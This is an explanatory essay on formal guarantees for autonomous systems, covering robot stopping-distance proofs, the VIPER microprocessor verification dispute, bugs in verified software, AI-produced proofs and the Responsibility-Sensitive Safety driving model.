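# Formal guarantees for autonomous systems, and whether regulators and the public can believe them

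## What is a formal guarantee, and who has to be convinced by it?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification whenever stated assumptions hold. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and programmers use the same methods to find bugs and security holes (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Researchers now want such proofs for driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and household robots, because testing leaves too many situations unexamined. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, says that testing and simulation alone are not sufficient evidence for certifying an autonomous robot.

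Engineers disagree about what makes a system autonomous, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineers' association IEEE, identifies three features that most people in the field accept: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, people seldom intervene, and the surroundings are complex and hard to predict. Intelligence is not one of these features, so a sophisticated welding robot in a car plant may still count only as automated, because the plant controls everything the robot can meet and its engineers can predict what the robot will do. A robot that carries groceries along a public pavement is autonomous, and it is much harder to prove anything about it because the proof needs a description of the street.

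### The parts of a guarantee

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways, whereas "drive safely" would be too vague. Checking that figure directly would mean running unverified cars on the road for a very long time, so engineers break it down into requirements on the sensors, the brakes and the control software.

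The proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For many complex systems, nobody can verify the machine itself, so engineers prove facts about a simplified model that keeps the characteristics relevant to the specification.

An assumption is a condition on the world, the hardware or people that the proof takes as given. For example, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), proves that a short program finds the remainder when one whole number is divided by another. He then points out that the proof relies on the machine doing exact whole-number arithmetic up to twice the number being divided. On a machine without that property, the program may go wrong even though the proof is correct.

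Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the model fit the real need and the real world. Suppose a pavement robot's specification is that it must never touch a pedestrian, and the robot always stops a centimetre short of people in wheelchairs, blocking their way. It passes verification but fails validation, because the specification leaves out something that pavement users need.

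The car industry also uses the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A very short example is "daylight driving on major highways." A proof's assumptions often come from this domain. If it includes only dry pavements, an engineer can turn that into a number, such as a minimum braking power, and use it in the proof.

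Put together, every formal guarantee has the same conditional form:

*If the assumptions A hold, the system never breaks the property G.*

When the assumptions A fail, the system may still behave well, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. If a system with a correct proof violates the guaranteed property G, then either something in A was false or the model did not describe the machine. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) recommends writing the description of the environment as a separate item in the statement to be proved, so that a reader can see what the proof assumes about the world. Seshia and colleagues also want designers to look for the weakest assumptions that still secure the property, and to choose ones that the system can monitor while it runs and that a human operator can understand. These aims can conflict, because an assumption that is easy to monitor may be stronger than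 the proof needs, and it will then fail more often.

### Two ways to a proof, and how they differ from a test

Dijkstra argued against relying on tests using the example of a hardware multiplier at his university, which multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so users needed all of them to be right. Since testing a sample could reveal faults but never show that none remained, Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of establishing the multiplier's correctness was to reason from its internal structure.

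Model checking does this by exhaustive search. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and writes the specification in a temporal logic, a formal language with words for "always", "never" and "eventually". For a pavement robot, a state could consist of the gap to an obstacle in centimetres, the speed in steps of 0.1 m/s, and whether the brakes are on. With a gap of up to 1.5 m and a speed of up to 1.5 m/s, there are fewer than 5,000 states. The software then looks for behaviour that the system allows but the specification forbids. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that this amounts to searching a graph for a reachable bad state. If the search finds none, the specification holds in the model. If it finds one, the path to that state is a counterexample, which shows step by step how the system violates the specification.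 *Model checking* (2019) describes counterexamples as extremely useful for debugging. The whole procedure is automatic, but it is limited by the number of states. Ten pedestrians with a thousand possible positions each already give 10³⁰ combinations.

Theorem proving replaces the search with deduction. The engineer describes the system using symbols instead of particular numbers and derives the property from axioms by fixed rules, while a program checks each step. One proof can then cover infinitely many cases, including every speed and braking power. The hard part is usually finding an invariant, a relation that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem prover KeYmaera on models that combine a robot's discrete decisions with the continuous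 physics of its motion. Their guarantees have the form F → [α]G, which means that from any starting state where F is true, every possible run of the program α leads only to states where G is true.

Testing still has one advantage over both methods, because a field test runs the real robot on a real floor, with whatever dirt and glare are there. A proof covers every behaviour of the model but cannot show whether the model is realistic. Mitsch and colleagues therefore treat tests, simulations and proofs as complements. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, arguing that no single technique can or should verify an autonomous system on its own.

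### A delivery robot that stops in time

Take a delivery robot that travels in a straight line at no more than 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It reacts to an obstacle within 0.2 s, then brakes at 1 m/s² or more until it stops. Its sensors detect every obstacle in its path from at least 1.5 m away. The property to prove is that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.

The robot travels at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m during the reaction time and at most 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m while braking to a stop. The total is 1.425 m, which leaves 7.5 cm to spare.

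An invariant turns this sum into a proof that covers every moment of the manoeuvre. If g is the gap to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, then g − v²/2 is the gap minus the distance the robot still needs to stop.

1. When the brakes come on, g is at least 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 and v²/2 is at most 1.125. The quantity is therefore at least 0.075.
2. While the robot brakes at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks at the rate v, and v²/2 shrinks at the rate v too. The difference stays the same. If the brakes work harder than that, v²/2 shrinks faster and the difference grows.
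3. So g − v²/2 never falls below 0.075 during braking. Since v²/2 cannot be negative, the gap itself never falls below 0.075 m. Before braking it was at least 1.2 m, and after the stop it no longer changes. The robot never touches the obstacle.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a far more general version, for robots that follow curves, make decisions over and over, and may speed up between decisions. With v for speed, b for braking power, ε for reaction time and A, in their notation, for maximum acceleration, their robot may pick a new course only if the gap exceeds

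v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + εv).

Setting A to zero gives 1.425 m, as in the example. Setting it to 1 m/s² gives 1.765 m, because a robot that is speeding up when the obstacle appears travels farther before it reacts and then has to brake from a higher speed. A sensor range of 1.5 m would be too short for that robot. The simple proof excludes this case only through the words "no more than 1.5 m/s".

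The proof takes a good deal more for granted:

- The sensor is clean and works in the available light, and it picks up every kind of obstacle, glass and thin poles included.
- The floor is dry and level enough for the brakes to deliver 1 m/s². At 0.93 m/s² the robot already makes contact. At half the assumed braking power it would need 2.55 m, and it would hit the obstacle at about 1 m/s.
- The computer reacts within 0.2 s every time, however busy it is. A delay of 0.25 s uses up the spare 7.5 cm.
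- The software on the robot does what the model describes.
- Nobody runs towards it. The robot takes up to 1.7 s to come to rest, and in that time a person running at 3 m/s covers 5.1 m.

An engineer can remove an assumption, but doing so has drawbacks. A second theorem by Mitsch and colleagues lets obstacles move in any direction up to a known top speed. For a runner at 3 m/s, the robot in the example would have to detect the person more than 6.5 m away. The guarantee is also weaker. The theorem establishes what roboticists call passive safety, which means that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens, but the runner can still crash into it.

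### Engineers, regulators and the public

In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies, one of them Coco Robotics, broke the glass of two Chicago bus shelters within a week. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* gives the top speed of Coco's robots as about 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s. A robot at that speed, with the reaction time and brakes of the example, would need about 2.9 m to stop. A bus shelter is stationary, so if either robot had carried a correct proof like the one above, its engineers would have known to look for a false assumption or a mismatch between model and machine.

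Engineers are the first audience for a guarantee. They can read the proof, and after a failure they want to know which part of it did not match the world. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that Serve Robotics, whose robot hit the first shelter, opened an investigation into the crash. Regulators must decide whether to permit the machine, usually without redoing the mathematics, and answer for the decision afterwards. In Chicago the regulator is the city, which is running a trial of the robots until May 2027. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that Mayor Brandon Johnson said the trial exists to evaluate the robots' performance. Alderman Walter Burnett said he would look at how well they complied with safety protocols before deciding on their future in his ward.

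The public shares the pavement with the robots without having asked for them. More than 3,700 people had signed a petition to end the deliveries, and its organiser complained about accessibility as well as safety. Coco described its crash as rare and isolated, the first collision of its kind in over a million miles of deliveries. Another alderman, Daniel La Spata, answered that two crashes in seven days was "not great" and asked what residents gained from the robots. A proof about stopping distances would not answer his question. Mousavi and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a system works as it should, from beneficiality, whether its decisions serve the people it affects. They think beneficiality may soon matter more.

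An assurance claim is a statement made to others that a system has a property such as safety, for example that a certain robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Because the audiences for these claims differ so much, four descriptions of a claim need to be distinguished.

A claim that a robot never does something is true if the robot never does it. A proof establishes this for a model of the robot, and the result applies to the robot on the street only to the extent that the proof's assumptions hold there.

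A formal guarantee is *believed* if people accept it, for whatever reason. Mousavi and colleagues similarly define trust as a belief or attitude towards a system, whether or not the system's actual trustworthiness justifies it. People can feel sympathy for a system even when it performs badly. A businessman whose security camera filmed the first Chicago crash told CBS News that he had felt a bit sorry for the robot.

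A formal guarantee is *credible* if it gives a competent outsider good reason to believe it. A checked proof provides part of that reason, and the rest has to come from evidence that the sensors, brakes and surroundings match the proof's assumptions. Developers often present the proof and this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. If a company keeps its assumptions secret, its claim may be true, but outsiders have little reason to accept it.

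It is *defensible* if its maker can justify it from records when someone challenges it, above all after a failure.

An accident in Tallinn, Estonia, in October 2026 shows the difference between a system being safe, outsiders having reason to believe it is safe, and its maker being able to defend it afterwards. A robot made by Starship Technologies reportedly entered a junction on a red light, a bus driver braked hard to avoid it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The company replied that its robots had crossed that junction more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). A day earlier, that record would have given an outsider a fair reason to believe that the robots crossed there safely. If the robot did enter on red, that belief was false, and the 4,000 successful crossings may never have included whatever went wrong this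 time. Starship opened an internal investigation. The head of the city's bus operator said that the robot drove away after the collision. Whether the company can defend its robot on that point and on the red light depends largely on what the robot recorded.

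## What does a correct proof leave unproved?

In December 1987 Charter Technologies, a small company in Worcester, England, published a brochure for a microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, had designed the chip, called VIPER, for aircraft, nuclear plants and other places where a computer fault could kill people. The motive, Kershaw (1987) wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, was that human error causes most accidents, and computer control could prevent many of them if computers were reliable enough to take charge of human lives. Within four years the claim of a proof had led to two critical reports, a lawsuit and questions in Parliament.

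### How much of VIPER anyone proved

The designers kept VIPER simple so that they could reason about it. It has few instructions and no interrupts (signals that make an ordinary processor break off its current task), and it stops when it detects an error. They described it at four levels, each more detailed than the one before:

1. The top level is a single function. It takes the contents of the registers and the memory and gives their contents after one instruction.
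2. The major-state level splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching the instruction or reading the memory.
3. The block level describes the main units of the chip, among them the arithmetic unit. Formulas describe what each unit computes, and a drawing shows how the units connect.
4. The gate level is the circuit design from which the manufacturers worked.

RSRE planned to prove that each level does what the level above it prescribes. Chained together, the proofs would show that the circuit executes every instruction as the top level requires. RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to do the upper part with a theorem prover, HOL, and she set out the limits of the result in a paper of her own (Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*). NASA later paid for an outside review, Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification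 of the VIPER Microprocessor*. Between them, the two documents give this picture:

| Link | Work done | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | Complete machine-checked proof | What the arithmetic unit computes |
| Major-state level to block level | None | The whole link |
| Top level to block level | Machine-checked account of what the block level does for every instruction | Proof that the results match the top level |
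| Block level to gate level | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | Proof that the patterns cover every case; the complete arithmetic unit |
| Gate level to physical chip | Tests on manufactured chips | Beyond the reach of proof |

The one finished proof took Cohn six months and more than a million steps of inference. It also exposed a mistake in the major-state description, which checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. An RSRE scientist had already proved the same link by hand, so the conclusion of that proof was false. The real chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents. Even after Cohn corrected the description, her proof covered little of what matters in a processor, because both levels contain the same unexpanded symbol for the arithmetic unit.

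The block level does contain the arithmetic, but the proof was not completed there. Addition, for example, is defined differently at the two levels. At the top level, VIPER copies the sign bit of each 32-bit word into an extra 33rd place, adds the two longer words and keeps the lowest 32 bits. At the block level, it adds the 32-bit words directly and keeps the lowest 32 bits. The results agree because the extra bit changes each number by either 0 or 2³², and keeping only the lowest 32 bits of the sum discards every multiple of 2³². A person can see this quickly, but a theorem prover needs a library of theorems about bit strings, and nobody had written one for HOL. Other operations were harder to match by eye. Cohn stopped because of these difficulties, a shortage of resources, and the possibility that the remaining work might have required intricate knowledge of a design that was not hers.

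Below the block level, RSRE used a shortcut it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test with a "don't care" value replaces two. This shortcut fails for adders, because a carry can depend on every digit. RSRE therefore split the 32-bit arithmetic unit into eight 4-bit slices. Each slice had only 512 combinations of two 4-bit numbers and a carry to test, compared with 2⁶⁴ combinations for two 32-bit numbers. The simulations caught real design errors, but only ordinary engineering argument supported the conclusion that correct slices made a correct whole.

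Cohn's warning about the word "verified" applies to more than the unfinished links. A proof relates a description meant to capture what the designers intended to one meant to capture what the device does. Logic cannot check whether either description is accurate, because an intention is in somebody's head and engineers can only observe and measure a chip. Cohn therefore wanted every claim of verification to state which behaviours it covers, down to what level of detail, and under which assumptions. For VIPER, such a statement would have been awkward because the top-level description omits two safety features, resetting the chip and stopping it when the memory fails to respond.

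Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although they accepted that RSRE had simulated and checked the chip thoroughly by ordinary engineering standards. They had an interest in the comparison, since Hunt had designed and verified a rival processor. But John Kershaw, the VIPER project leader, conceded in the review's foreword that the proof was incomplete, though he remained confident that the chip was right.

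### The lawsuit

The first commercial customer was Teknis, an Australian company building a railway signalling system around the chip. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a Computer Weekly report that Teknis was threatening legal action against the ministry and Charter. Cohn had delivered her critical findings to RSRE in May 1988. Charter said it had not seen them until mid-1989.

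In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation. It alleged that nobody had proved the design and that it had wasted money and staff time as a result. The ministry denied this and required the company to provide £75,000 as security for legal costs. According to an article from The Independent in RISKS Digest (1991), Charter ceased trading on 2 May, dropped the case and prepared for liquidation. Its managing director blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. The liquidators did not take the matter up with the ministry (Hansard, *charter technologies liquidation*), so no judge ever ruled on what a seller must do before advertising a proof. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, thought the affair revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof".

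The government argued that theoreticians might debate whether VIPER was "proved", but that RSRE had used the best methods available and nobody had found an error in the design. In the same answer, it disclosed that the ministry was not using VIPER in any of its own safety-critical computer systems (Hansard, 1991). Three years earlier, a minister had expected the chip to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

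The advertisement made a claim about a proof, and RSRE held a report that contradicted it. VIPER may well have worked perfectly, but that would not have made the claim defensible. Charter would also have had to explain the claim, since it had printed it in its own brochure.

### The older dispute about proofs of programs

Alan Turing proved a small program correct as early as 1948, according to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989). By the 1970s some computer scientists hoped to do the same for software in general. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that those computer scientists were bound to fail because they had misunderstood why mathematicians believe a theorem. Mathematicians almost never write out every logical step. They believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms,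 use it elsewhere and find nothing wrong. Finding a flaw this way can take time. A published proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw.

A proof that a program is correct gets no such scrutiny, because it is extremely long and dull. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why anyone would read one, and so no reason to trust it. They had other objections. Programmers change real software all the time, and each change calls for a new proof. A program's requirements start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification must also be informal. Belief in a proof can also make designers careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

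Pomerantz (1979), a business manager, wrote a *Letter to the Editor* thanking the journal for a paper that explained why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed with the paper in his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later commented that it had compared sensible engineering without any verification with the most naive version of verification, although he admitted that there were plenty of naive advocates.

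The objection about readers has weakened, because a small program can check every step of a proof that no person will ever read, and other people can write independent checkers. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never pass a complex real program. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that researchers have since produced strong proofs about operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone control software. The objection about the informal step still holds. Cohn encountered this problem on VIPER, and faster computers do not remove it.

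The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the debate in 1988 with an article later reprinted in a collection (Fetzer (2001), in *Program Verification*). He attacked the idea that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal everything that will happen when it runs, a view he attributed to the computer scientist Tony Hoare. According to Barwise's summary in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer argued that an algorithm is an abstract object, so mathematicians can prove things about it conclusively, but a running program is part of a physical machine. People learn how physical machines behave from experience, which never gives certainty.

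Ten verification researchers replied that nobody in the field promised certainty about hardware, and called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*). Three others answered the argument itself, pointing out that a physical gate behaves very nearly like its mathematical counterpart, and that anyone who dismisses the connection must also dismiss physics. Barwise, a logician, agreed with Fetzer that a theorem about a model is not a theorem about the thing modelled, but denied that this makes verification pointless, since all applied mathematics has the same limitation and computers fit their models better than most things do.

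Both sides appealed to Cohn's work. The ten researchers recommended her VIPER report as a technical reference, and Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper while admitting that she rejected his analysis. Her evidence does not fully support either side. Fetzer was right that no proof can cover the physical chip, but VIPER's missing proofs were all between one mathematical description and another, where proof was possible but nobody had finished it.

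### Four ways for a proven system to go wrong

If a system fails despite a correct proof, at least one of four causes is responsible: a wrong specification, a wrong model, errors in code or tools outside the proof, or a false assumption.

A specification can be wrong because it is incomplete, even if it looks thorough. According to VIPER's informal description, the chip stops when the result of an addition is too large to fit. The top level of the formal specification defines addition only as an operation on strings of bits and never connects those strings with positive and negative whole numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a VIPER program adds two such numbers correctly. Specifications for vehicles have the same weakness, and researchers have found a flaw in a published formula for safe following distance.

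An error in a model can go unnoticed throughout a long proof. When Cohn translated VIPER's block diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two connecting lines. She then used HOL to deduce plausible results about a circuit that did not exist. Every step of the deduction was valid, so the proof did not expose the mistake, and she found it only much later while looking unsystematically through the description.

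For an autonomous vehicle, the model has to include the surroundings as well. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. It may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

where x is the position of the car and m that of the sign. The other letters have the same meaning as in the delivery robot's stopping condition, and the inequality is that condition multiplied by 2b. The proof treats m as known. A real car has to work it out from camera images. If the vision software places the sign two metres too far away, the car can satisfy the inequality at every moment and still stop two metres past the line. Fulton and colleagues built a system that locates objects by matching them against stored pictures and then applies rules of this kind, but they had no proof that the matching is reliable.

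That error can also count as a false assumption if the engineers wrote down "the car knows where the sign is" as a condition. Writing it down matters in practice because someone can then monitor the condition. VIPER's proofs assumed that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the memory always answers in time. Cohn stated both conditions, but the advertising omitted them. Conditions about people, such as how quickly a driver takes over, are even harder to ensure.

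Code and tools outside the proof have received the most systematic study. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on results. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested the running systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

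| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proven part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proven protocols | 0 |

The researchers had specifically searched the protocols for bugs during more than eight months of work. One bug in Chapar fits more than one category, because the proof assumed a network that never delivers the same message twice, but the connecting code used one that sometimes does. In IronFleet's tools, a crash of the prover could be reported as a successful proof. Three research prototypes are too few to give a general error rate, but the team used the pattern of bugs to build a testing tool aimed at the boundary of the proof. The tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

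A similar pattern had already appeared in tests of compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, ran each through several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. This included CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Its errors were in the unproven front end and in the model of the target machine, which lacked a limit on the size of a number. They found no errors in the proven middle, and by early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time to test the version then in development without finding a wrong translation.

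Later work examined the tools themselves. In *Testing Dafny*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) applied random testing to the language and verifier that IronFleet's developers had used. They found 31 bugs in the verifier and its compilers, and Dafny's developers confirmed all of them. An error in a verifier is worse than one in an ordinary program because it may let a false proof through for every system that relies on the verifier. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the parts of CompCert that users still have to take on trust. These include the models of the source and target languages and some of the ways the compiler calls outside code.

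These studies give good reason to trust the proven part of a system more than the rest. They also show that an advertisement for a "verified" system is uninformative unless the seller says which part has been proven.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, described in its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days, whereas Cohn had needed six months for one link in the VIPER proof.

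The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. De Millo and colleagues had trusted readers to find such errors and had expected nothing from formal proofs, but here the formal proof revealed mistakes that readers had missed. The social process that De Millo and colleagues trusted still worked fairly well, because mathematicians had been right to believe the theorem.

For engineers, the most direct effect is that proofs take less work. Two of Cohn's three reasons for stopping were a shortage of resources and a missing library of theorems, and AI agents can now supply both. The objection that each change to a program needs a new proof is also much weaker if a new proof takes hours. And developers can extend proofs to the connecting code, which used to be too tedious to verify and is where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

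When proofs take little work, mistakes in what is being proved may be easier to miss. A proof checker catches steps that do not follow, which is how the errors in the classification came to light, but it does not catch a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. For example, the delivery robot could satisfy the requirement that it never hit a stationary obstacle by never leaving the depot. An engineer could also mistype the assumptions so that the braking power must be at least 1 m/s² and at most 0.1 m/s², which is impossible. "If the assumptions hold, the robot never hits an obstacle" is then true of every robot, including one without brakes, and an AI prover will find the proof almost at once. Someone who had to work on the proof for six months would probably have noticed the mistake.

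Many people now conclude that specifying has become harder than proving in verification. As recently as 2025, the evidence pointed the other way. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on small programming tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The best model wrote an adequate specification for about half the tasks and a working proof for fewer than one in twenty. The classification shows how quickly that has changed, at least in mathematics.

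Mathematics is also the most favourable case. The statement of the classification is very short compared with its proof, and specialists have agreed for decades on what it should say. They still have to check the formal definitions, but the theorem doesn't have to match the behaviour of a machine or a street. Software is a less favourable case. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in unproven code and only 3 were in specifications. Much of the work needed to remove such bugs is still specification, because nobody can prove the connecting code correct without first writing down what the network and the disk are supposed to do.

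An AI agent could take only seconds to prove a delivery robot's stopping distance, and could also draft a list of the proof's assumptions. Engineers would still have to measure whether those assumptions hold for the physical robot, and keep checking, because brakes wear and sensors get dirty.

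## Can a driver's duty of care be written as a formula?

The delivery robot in the first example only had to stop for things that stand still. A car in traffic also has to allow for what other drivers might do, and the law sets only a general standard for how much. Under negligence law, drivers owe other people a duty of care, meaning that they must take reasonable care when their actions could cause harm. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable, usually after a crash, but the programmers of a driverless car have to decide in advance.

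*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical version of a driver's duty of care, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that makes cameras for driver-assistance systems. They wanted RSS to match how people understand the duty, to let a car drive at a normal pace, and to be simple enough for engineers to prove that a car complies. These aims can conflict. A rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed would be careful and easy to state, but a car that followed it would block traffic.

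### Five rules and a following distance

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers already know:

1. Keep far enough back that you don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid every crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors turned these into conditions on distances, speeds and accelerations. The best-known condition comes from the first rule. It applies to two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, and requires the follower to keep a gap of at least

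d = vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Where possible, the letters here are the same as for the delivery robot:

- v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's speed.
- ε is the follower's response time, the longest delay before it starts to brake.
- A is the most that the follower may accelerate during that delay.
- b is the braking that the follower can always manage.
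- B is the hardest braking that the follower has to expect from the leader.

The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance and match the delivery robot's stopping condition. The last term is the distance the leader covers while braking. The follower can subtract it because the leader does not stop instantly.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 36.75 m to stop. The leader stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be at least 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m, or just over a second of driving at 20 m/s.

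When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous and the follower must make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than A. After that it must brake at b or harder until it stops or the gap is safe again. If it stops, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The leader must not brake harder than B.

The proof that the follower never hits the leader is an induction over time:

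1. Before the follower sets off, it has not hit anyone from behind, and it may only set off when the gap is safe.
2. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no collision.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, the follower makes the proper response. The formula already allows for the worst that can happen next, so the follower either gets back to a safe gap or stops in time.
4. In both cases the follower continues only from a safe gap, and the argument starts again at step 2.

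Similar definitions cover sideways gaps, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a car responds to whichever gap became unsafe last. For example, it responds to the sideways gap when a neighbouring car drifts towards it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collision can occur if all road users comply, which they call "utopia".

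The need for a proof also influenced what counts as careful driving under RSS. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit, because the basic responses never contradict each other. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS therefore leaves such manoeuvres to its fifth rule, which requires them only when they do not conflict with the basic responses.

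### Causing a crash and being in one

RSS guarantees that a car following it never causes a crash. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. The car can still be in a crash. On a motorway with traffic on every side, it has no escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and it can only avoid ever being in that position by staying off the road.

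Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules of the road to a contract. Each road user may rely on the others to follow the rules, and must follow them so that the others can rely on that road user. Human drivers will sometimes break this contract, so Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect an end to accidents.

The difference between causing a crash and being in one matters most for people on foot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car "is not responsible". The car can therefore drive past a waiting pedestrian at normal speed. Many human drivers would slow down if the pedestrian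 were a small child, and a court might well decide that reasonable care required it.

Under RSS, there can even be a crash for which nobody is responsible. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance. That driver broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether anyone can blame the driver who swerved.

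### Who should choose the numbers?

Someone must choose values for the response time, the acceleration and the two braking limits before the formula can give a required gap. The table shows how much that gap changes with the braking limits when both cars travel at 20 m/s and the other values stay as above. The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

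| Follower's braking, at least | Leader's braking, at most | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | about 2,700 |
| 6 m/s² | 12.57 m/s² | 31.1 m | about 2,000 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,600 |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 47 m | about 1,400 |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 95.5 m | about 700 |

Engineers use "permissiveness" to mean the freedom a system has to act without breaking its safety constraints. A following car that can count on only 2 m/s² of braking, perhaps on a slippery road, has to leave a gap of 95.5 m, and other drivers will keep pulling into it. Cautious values make the proof's assumptions more likely to hold in reality, but they also make the car less useful.

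The leader's braking limit is especially hard to choose because a car cannot detect what brakes and tyres the vehicle ahead has. Jack Weast, then in charge of automated-vehicle standards at Mobileye, set out the problem in a presentation on RSS, *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*. He listed test results for six vehicles, from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. All six can brake harder than the 8 m/s² in the worked example, a value that Hasuo also quotes from a study of car-following. If the Porsche makes an emergency stop 22 m ahead of the follower in that example, the follower could hit it at about 10 m/s.

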